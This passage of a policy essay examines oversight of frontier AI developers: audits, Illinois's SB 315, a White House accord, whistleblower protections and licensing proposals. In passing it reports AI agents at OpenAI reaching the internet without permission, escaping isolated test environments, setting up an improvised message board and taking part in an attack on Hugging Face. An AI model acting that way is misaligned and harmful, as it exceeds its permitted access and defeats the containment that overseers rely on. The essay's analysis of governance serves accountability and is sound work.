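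An audit like this could have quickly settled the dispute over Google's Deep Think. Google said it had run additional evaluations, and an auditor could have checked this against the logs without revealing what the tests contained. An audit would have been less useful for GPT-5.3-Codex, where the dispute was mostly about what OpenAI's framework meant. An auditor can interpret an ambiguous clause, but that interpretation settles the dispute only if the auditor has the authority to decide.

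### Did the committee hear in time to act?

Now suppose that the company ran the whole test properly and got a bad result. The testers had the result at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the chief executive heard about it on Thursday. The board's safety committee, which can halt a release, received it at 10 a.m. on Friday, deep in a long set of papers. The company released the model at noon that day. The committee's rules require 24 hours' notice of a meeting, so it could not have called one in time.

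A governance auditor would find that the committee could not have stopped the release, because the test result took 97 hours to reach it, leaving two hours to use a power that takes at least 24 hours to exercise. A conformity auditor might find nothing wrong, because the company ran the test and its framework may not set a deadline for telling the directors the result.

To reach this finding, the auditor needs the committee's rules, papers and minutes, and time-stamped messages between the testers and the executives. The auditor should also interview testers and directors privately, because a summary can arrive on time and still be misleading. Finally, the auditor should check whether committee members have business ties to the company, and whether anyone has ignored or reversed the committee's decisions.

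If the committee had instead received the result on Monday, discussed it thoroughly and approved the release anyway, it would have passed this part of a governance audit. It might have decided badly, and the release might have broken a promise, but the directors would have had the information they needed.

Deciding who should act on a finding of bad governance is harder. An auditor would normally report to the board, but the board may be the problem or be too weak to fix it. The finding therefore needs to reach someone who can change the board or its powers. This could be the charity regulators at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, but at Meta it is only Zuckerberg.

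The WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal is the closest thing to a governance audit that a frontier developer is known to have had. The lawyers had access to documents and interviews, but they investigated a single crisis after it was over.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the Act.

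The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and identify any material deviations. This conformity audit is most of the job, but the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and governance processes, and recommend improvements where appropriate. Because the frameworks must cover internal governance, a developer that promised to give its safety committee every adverse result within a day would have to show the auditor that it did.

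Illinois doesn't require a full governance audit, however. An auditor who assesses "governance processes" could look at how staff approve a release without examining whether the directors depend on the chief executive or could enforce a decision to dismiss him or her. The scope of the audits will depend largely on how the first auditors interpret the phrase and whether the attorney general objects to a narrow reading.

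The audit will also usually come too late to stop the conduct it finds. A developer that skipped a test in February 2028 might not have to publish the finding until early 2029. The prospect of an audit could still deter the developer from skipping the test. For faster warnings, Illinois separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

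To get the bill passed, its sponsors agreed to late amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic, the organisation Secure AI, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Republican senators, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and postponed some of the law's duties, including the audit, from 2027 to 2028. The delay gives auditors time to learn the work and opponents time to challenge the law. Trump had signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

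Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal more directly with who should do the auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get a defence in lawsuits over injuries their models caused. This defence is valuable enough that developers would look for the certifier with the easiest standards. The attorney general could refuse or withdraw a designation, so the scheme would work only if the attorney general watched the certifiers closely. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. It leaves open what developers must do, so it would be most useful alongside a law like Illinois's.

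### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor sees a company periodically, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside it. In his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies give outside teams "employee-like access" so that the teams could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Anthropic committed to providing this access unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

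Embedded evaluators could do much of what an annual audit can't. In the example of the 200 questions, an evaluator would see the same day that staff were testing an old version, while the company could still correct the mistake. At OpenAI in May 2026, an evaluator who saw an agent reach the internet without permission might have asked who else knew.

It is less clear what evaluators could do about a problem, because access lets them see it but doesn't guarantee them the right to tell anyone outside the company. An employee with the same access would usually owe the company confidentiality. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but they work for and report to the government. Under a voluntary pledge, the company would choose the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, most likely when their work became inconvenient.

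Elon Musk proposed that leading developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. A rival would have no reason to be lenient, and it already employs people with the right skills. But it would have reasons to exaggerate faults, and the company under test would have reasons to hide its best work. Two rivals could also quietly agree to be lenient with each other.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports, citing Politico, that OpenAI announced its support in mid-September. A statute could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators at will and give them a regulator to report to, but its value would depend on whether it included those protections. An earlier Senate bill, the VET AI Act of 2024, would only have directed a federal standards agency to write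 voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, and it lapsed.

A federal audit law looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments instead, and Trump opposed legislation because he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Alaska Native News.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft had representatives at the meeting, but it isn't among the signatories. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to put in place:

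- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team with the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended";
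- an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and wrote that they were committed to the controls whether or not a law required them.

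On paper this addresses both failures. The internal team and the outside auditor would check the company's conduct and report to the board committee, which would then not have to rely on the chief executive's account. OpenAI's outside directors would have benefited from such reports in 2023, when they distrusted what Altman told them.

But the auditor has no explicit duty to check the committee. The signatories asked for an outside opinion on controls, monitoring and detection, which is something like a conformity audit. The accord also creates a new governance body, but it doesn't provide for a governance audit to show whether that body works. An auditor could report that every control was sound, and the directors could still receive the report too late to use it.

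"Operating as intended" is also a weak standard, because the company decides what it intends. An auditor using this standard should have objected to the isolated environments that failed to contain OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but perhaps not to the decision to test the agents with fewer safeguards.

The table compares the accord with Illinois's law, drawing on Cooley, Latham & Watkins and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

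| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the audit compulsory?** | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| **Who can be the auditor?** | Someone with relevant expertise and none of the conflicts of interest the law specifies | The accord calls for independence but does not define it |
| **Who receives the full report?** | The developer, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | The board committee |
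| **What does the public see?** | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| **What is the penalty?** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to KQED, "almost a constitution". Zuckerberg called it "a start". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke predicted more promises "made and broken in secret". Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Action compared the companies to an arsonist who wants to be a firefighter. These critics mostly object to self-regulation itself, and would presumably have opposed almost any voluntary text.

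Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. He considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The National Law Review article also presents the accord as promising, mainly as a model for legislation. A rule that requires independent testing of a company's controls may stay useful for longer than one that prescribes the controls, since the technology changes so quickly. But the article notes that the accord does not specify how the board committee should operate, or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

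Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. Two of them could therefore both announce a successful audit after very different examinations. The companies' regular meetings might eventually produce a shared method, but Wheeler's objection would still apply because the companies would have written it.

The accord is itself a voluntary safety commitment, so the reasons for doubting such commitments apply to it too. In its original form it would also have been hard to break, because it had no deadlines and a company without an auditor could always say it was still looking for one.

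The companies made it more definite on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) identifies this as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Citing the White House, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
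- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance with the accord.

This is progress, because an outsider can now say in advance what would count as missing a deadline. At the time of the meeting, though, the evidence of implementation consisted of plans. The dates are also in an odd order, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and the committee could meet on the day those standards were due, with very little to review. The promise about the committee is the weakest, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting has arguably kept its word even if it never holds one.

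The committee's effect will vary by company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so the accord may change little there beyond adding the auditor's reports. At Meta and xAI, a new committee would give some directors better information, but the accord does not protect them from removal by the founder, unlike the FTC's settlement, which protected the members of Facebook's privacy committee.

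### The company pays the auditor

Illinois and the signatories of the accord both leave the developer to hire its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, the firm had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

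The best evidence that an auditor's independence matters comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

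The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. This probably makes the problem worse for AI, because a lenient auditor is harder to catch.

Illinois has partly addressed this. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. A rule like this would normally forbid the auditor to own shares in the company, but it can't forbid the audit fee. The state could go further by collecting that fee from the developer and choosing the auditor itself. This would need little new administration, because large developers already have to pay the state fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

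Choosing auditors at random works only if there are enough good auditors. Few organisations outside the companies can assess a frontier model, and many of those depend on developers for access. Registration like that in AB 1405 would help to expose bad auditors, but it would not alone produce many more competent ones. An easier reform would be to have independent directors, rather than the chief executive, hire the auditor, though this helps only if the directors really are independent. American law has required independent directors to hire the financial auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal.

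### What a pass is worth, and who learns of a failure

A conformity audit is easy to pass if the company's policy is vague. If the company promised only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, the auditor will look for a record that someone considered it, and will probably find one. The company can then advertise a clean audit, which may leave the public more misinformed than no audit would have.

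Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting what they could not test. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises, only 10 of them are specific enough to check, and the company kept all 10. Reporting "full compliance" would be accurate but very misleading. It would be better to report that the company kept all 10 promises the auditor could test, and that the other 30 were too vague to test. Publishing this would embarrass the company into writing clearer promises, or at least make it easier for a legislature to require them.

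An audit report that goes only to the board is useful only if the board can act on it. Under the accord, a committee of directors afraid of the chief executive could receive a damning report and do nothing, and nobody outside the company would know. But a report might strengthen a board that wanted to act. If an outside auditor had documented false statements about safety reviews before November 2023, and OpenAI's directors had been free to share the findings, fewer employees might have signed the letter threatening to leave.

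Illinois avoids relying on the board by sending the full report to two public bodies and a redacted one to everyone else, but people may be less frank with the auditor as a result. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that discussed its worst results mainly through its lawyers might be able to withhold some of them from the auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access among the Act's provisions, but disputes over privilege will show how far that access extends.

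A company can also limit an investigation by choosing what it covers, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face intrusion. If a statute had set the scope, the auditor could have insisted on also examining the May warning.

Even a well-informed regulator may not be able to make the company change. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She would supplement testing with measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed safety checks, a clear division of responsibilities, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Illinois has some of these measures, but in Cooley's account the auditor only recommends improvements, and the developer has no stated duty to adopt them. If a company complied with its framework but told its directors about bad results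 too late, the auditor could criticise the delay, but the attorney general might have no violation to punish.

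## Whistleblower law

Employees know many of the things that auditors, directors and regulators have to ask about. They run the safety tests and are sometimes in the room when managers decide to release a model despite bad results. Whistleblower law encourages employees to report what they know by making it illegal for an employer to punish them for it. A report protected in this way is called a protected disclosure. To qualify, it usually has to be about a kind of problem the law covers and be made to someone the law recognizes.

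Who should receive a whistleblower's report depends on the failure. A board that distrusts its chief executive needs employees to be able to reach it without going through that executive. When a regulator is enforcing a safety policy, employees need to be able to report outside the company, because the directors may be as keen as the executives to keep a breach quiet.

The safety framework that OpenAI had in 2024 made it hard for its directors to get independent reports. As Caputo points out, the chief executive only had to consult the board before choosing the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and nothing in the framework protected them from removal. If the Preparedness Team found a risk, the group could recommend doing nothing about it. The directors therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for the information they needed to check him. Caputo proposes that safety staff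 report directly to the board. This would help the directors, but a regulator would still see the reports only if the directors passed them on.

### The gap for voluntary policies

Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. A voluntary safety policy is not a law, so an employee who reports that the company ignored its policy may have no protection, even if doing so was dangerous.

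In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet its own launch date. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, summarised the report in a letter to Altman, noting that several employees said the company had "squeezed" the process. No American law at the time required those tests. An employee who complained to a state official would have needed another legal basis, such as a claim that OpenAI had deceived its customers about testing, and few people would risk their jobs on such a theory without a lawyer.

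SB 53 narrows this gap by making it a violation of California law for a large developer to depart from its published framework, so an employee who reports a departure is now reporting a violation of law. The statute also preserves the right of employees outside safety roles to report such violations under section 1102.5, so the change helps all of the company's staff in California.

Employees may still have no violation to report if the company's safety framework is too vague to break. A chief executive who misleads the directors about a safety review doesn't necessarily violate the framework either.

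### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the report, which the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this was probably worth millions of dollars for each person.

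Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision allowing it, but wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, Vox published leaked company documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider reports that one, dated 10 April 2023, had Altman's signature, and that some departing employees had been given only seven days to sign their agreements. Gizmodo reports that other senior executives had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk.

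On 23 May, OpenAI reversed its policy and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its exit paperwork. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

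The fact that OpenAI never carried out the threat is a weak defence. Suppose a former researcher had $2 million in vested equity and saw a 10% chance that the company would cancel it if she spoke out. Her expected loss from speaking would be $200,000, and she would gain almost nothing personally, so most people in her position would keep quiet.

In June a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent warnings about risk. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

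One or more anonymous whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The SEC was an odd place to take a worry about AI safety, but it has a rule against obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

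- they banned criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- they required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- they required employees to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations;
- they made employees give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The complainants wanted the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. KKC, which describes the agreements as illegal, is the complainants' law firm and so not a neutral source. Grassley asked Altman in August whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how often employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

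The episode makes it less reassuring that few former employees had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking a safety promise before May 2024. One possible reason is that they could have lost a lot of money by doing so. Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team's computing power stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares. The episode doesn't directly support the claim that companies break their safety commitments, because OpenAI had never promised that former employees could criticise it.

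The main question for the claim about boards is whether Altman told the truth about what he knew. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for Anthropic, a competitor, accused him in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his involvement. Altman's signature is better evidence, but executives sign many documents without reading them closely, and it doesn't prove that he knew how managers were using the clause. Even if the accusation is true, it is about lying to employees, not directors. The agreements could still have weakened the board, since a safety researcher who had just left might have feared that a frank conversation with a director would count as criticism.

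### Who can report what, and to whom

The table compares the staff protections that the California Legislature passed in SB 53 with those in a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), a general whistleblower law that now covers reports about the AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
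| **Who is covered?** | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, some job applicants, and former staff | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| **What can they report?** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Conduct that breaks the AI Act or defeats its purpose | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a serious danger, or security weak enough to let someone steal an advanced system |
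| **To whom?** | The attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate | The company, regulators and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company with power to act |
| **What is the remedy?** | Court orders against retaliation and legal fees, on top of other California remedies | Full compensation and temporary court protection | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |
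| **Status in late 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies to AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | Not passed |

SB 53 and the federal bill would have protected a report to an official despite OpenAI's exit agreement, at least for the people they cover. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety employees from reporting to the attorney general, and the federal bill would make its protections impossible to sign away. But the agreement Vox reported on banned criticism, and neither text protects someone who talks to a newspaper. The EU directive sometimes does, for instance if regulators have failed to act in time or the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

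The EU directive is also the easiest for employees to use in court. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did. Under SB 53, employees must first show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

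### SB 53's narrow definition of an employee

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its list of eligible employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Luskin (2025), a technology policy researcher at Princeton, praised the law for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights, but thought it fell short overall.

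Employees who notice a danger by accident have less protection than those paid to look for it. Suppose an engineer who maintains training software finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company has fully followed its framework. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the danger, even though no one has broken a law. The engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which would not apply because it protects only reports of violations.

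Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI, might have been in this position. He led work on research tools, and xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he alleges that he warned executives that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. He also alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba tried to avoid an audit required by EU rules by misrepresenting figures for a coding model, and that Musk had to intervene. Kim says Ba then dismissed him shortly before he was due to present his safety findings to colleagues.

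No court has tested these allegations, and xAI had not commented when the article appeared. Many of them concern lawbreaking. A lawyer has good reason to present a safety warning this way, since a warning that Grok was merely dangerous might not have been a protected disclosure. If Kim is right about Musk, a useful channel at xAI would have bypassed Ba and gone to Musk, because the directors had little power of their own.

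SB 53 gives safety employees a channel to the board. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company, update the employee who reported every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. A safety employee could therefore tell the directors that the chief executive was concealing a violation, and the company wouldn't have to show the chief executive the report.

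The law's weakness is the delay it allows. Suppose OpenAI's directors had received their second-quarter reports on 15 May 2026, and an employee had reported the agents' improvised message board at the end of May. The company could have waited until 30 September to share the employee's report with the directors, about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring urgent reports to reach independent directors within a day or two would be much more useful.

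Reports made through the channel may also reach the wrong board. At OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and at Anthropic the trustees are not directors of the company. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect reports to certain people inside the company, but neither clearly protects an employee who reports to a nonprofit parent or a trust.

### Europe and Washington

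The EU directive is unusual in protecting directors as well as staff. An outside director who found evidence of a violation and was failing to persuade the rest of the board could take that evidence to a regulator.

EU whistleblower protection for reports about the AI Act is very new. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool before that protection began. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the office's warning that people who broke confidentiality agreements to use the tool had no legal protection against retaliation. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, some reports already qualified for protection because they also involved product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

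The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a report about an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack might not qualify for protection. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little help to an employee fired in California.

The federal bill would do the most to close the gap for voluntary policies because it covers any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure breaks no law. It would protect an employee who reported rushed tests of a dangerous model, even if the company had promised nothing. It would also protect reports of weak security around model weights, which outsiders know almost nothing about.

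Companies could object that employees and managers often honestly disagree about the appropriate response, and that the bill would let employees who lose the disagreement take trade secrets to the government. This is a real drawback, but the bill limits it by requiring the employee to reasonably believe that the danger is serious and by protecting only reports to officials and to people within the company who can act.

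Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. An engineer on $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would be owed $1.2 million in doubled back pay. That is generous, but the engineer's shares may be worth more, and their value would have to be recovered as damages.

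Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and 22 groups later endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to the Senate health, education, labour and pensions committee, where it seems to have stalled. In September 2026 the National Whistleblower Center was still asking the public to sign a petition supporting it.

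Nobody outside government knows yet how often employees use the laws already in force. California exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and its attorney general doesn't have to publish the first anonymised summary of them until 1 January 2027. No retaliation case under SB 53's new protections appears to have become public.

### What a report cannot do

A legal right to report helps only if someone recognises that there is something to report. The OpenAI staff who saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 may have needed a better understanding of what they had seen more than they needed protection from retaliation.

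Directors also need the power to use what they learn. OpenAI's outside directors had a detailed case against Altman in 2023 and still could not make his dismissal last. Whistleblower protection would not have given them more power, though it might have made it easier to show the staff some of the evidence, because the executives who supplied it would have had less to fear.

Regulators can also struggle to act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports such a danger to California's attorney general if it is catastrophic, but the attorney general can seek penalties under the statute only for violations. To stop the company from releasing a dangerous model, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that some other law applied, such as public nuisance law, and might have only a couple of days to do so.

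## Licensing

A licensing law would put the burden of persuasion on the developer instead of the attorney general. The developer would need a licence from a regulator before training or releasing a model. The regulator would attach conditions to the licence and could refuse or withdraw it.

The other remedies mostly leave the decision to release a model with the company. Auditors and whistleblowers can report on that decision, and courts may punish it later. Under licensing, an outside body decides whether the model can be released, so safety depends less on directors resisting a chief executive or the company keeping its promises. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and then argued with its critics about which safeguards its framework required. If those safeguards had been a condition of a licence, OpenAI would have had to win that argument before releasing the model.

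### A condition on the product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before American airlines can carry passengers in it. If the aircraft has more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must show that a full load of people can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. When Airbus tested its A380 in 2006, 873 people left through 8 of the 16 exits in 78 seconds. If they had taken more than 90 seconds, Airbus would have had to change the cabin or settle for fewer seats.

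An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that a model gives very little help with biological weapons. This would turn a voluntary commitment into a legal condition, which the company could not reinterpret or revise alone. xAI said that its limit on dishonesty did not cover a coding model, but under a licence it would have needed the regulator to agree before the release. Anthropic also could not have dropped a duty to pause by rewriting its own policy.

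Choosing the number is hard, though. Engineers know roughly how quickly a fire makes a cabin unsurvivable, so the 90-second limit has some basis in physics. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence what score on a test of biological knowledge makes a model safe to release.

### A condition on the people in charge

A British bank needs regulators' approval before it appoints a chief executive. It has to satisfy them that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and they can withdraw their approval later. The bank's directors can still dismiss a chief executive without asking anyone.

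Under a rule like this, OpenAI's board could still have dismissed Altman in November 2023, but reinstating him four days later would have been much harder because he would presumably have needed fresh approval. The regulator could have demanded documents from both sides, and would have had to decide whether he had misled the directors, a question that the published summary of the WilmerHale review left open. The regulator might well have approved him, since the evidence was disputed. Some staff might also have left while waiting for the decision.

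The rule would also have weakened the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft, because Microsoft would have needed a licence too, and approval for whoever ran its new laboratory. A mass departure could still have ruined OpenAI, but the staff could not have escaped supervision by moving.

Banking law also regulates boards. Large American banks must have a risk committee with an independent chair, and a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. A chief safety officer with the same reporting line could have told OpenAI's directors about a skipped review without going through Altman. A regulator could impose similar conditions on Meta and xAI, because it can refuse a company a licence regardless of how many votes the founder controls.

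### Proposals in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for licensing AI companies. The text from Blumenthal's office covers sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. An independent body would run the scheme and could audit applicants. The framework therefore addresses broken commitments but does not regulate developers' boards, because its strict conflict-of-interest rules apply to the regulator's staff and not to the developers' directors.

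Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The two senators' later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is much weaker. It would prohibit a developer from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model even after alarming test results. The bill mentions licensing only as one of the subjects on which the department would have to make recommendations within 360 days.

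Several stronger proposals followed in 2026. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

| Proposal | Would a developer need permission? | Status in late 2026 |
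|---|---|---|
| **Blumenthal and Hawley's framework (2023)** | Yes, a licence | Not law |
| **Risk Evaluation Act (2025)** | No, but it would have to take part in federal tests before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| **FRONTIER Act (June 2026)** | No, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency | Introduced in the House |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026)** | Yes, to develop or distribute certain advanced models, with separate approval before deployment | In committee |
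| **National AI Charter Act (October 2026)** | Yes, a charter for the company and approval for each high-risk system | A framework, not yet a bill |

Unlike a licensing requirement, the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not stop a developer until the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the government would have to notice the danger first. The power would have been of little use in July 2026, when OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing. A licence for testing could have required better isolation before the tests began.

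The charter proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has the most detailed governance conditions. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and compliant.

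The officer and the certificates would help directors get reliable information. The board seats would do less for the board's independence, because three such directors on a board of nine could still lose every vote six to three. Leaving the largest charters to Congress also seems unwise. A company could lobby hundreds of politicians for renewal, and few of them could judge its safety tests.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

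Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously supported laws that made developers disclose more, because he thought the risks were too unclear for anyone to write good rules about them. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and companies. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted regulation modelled on the FAA's.

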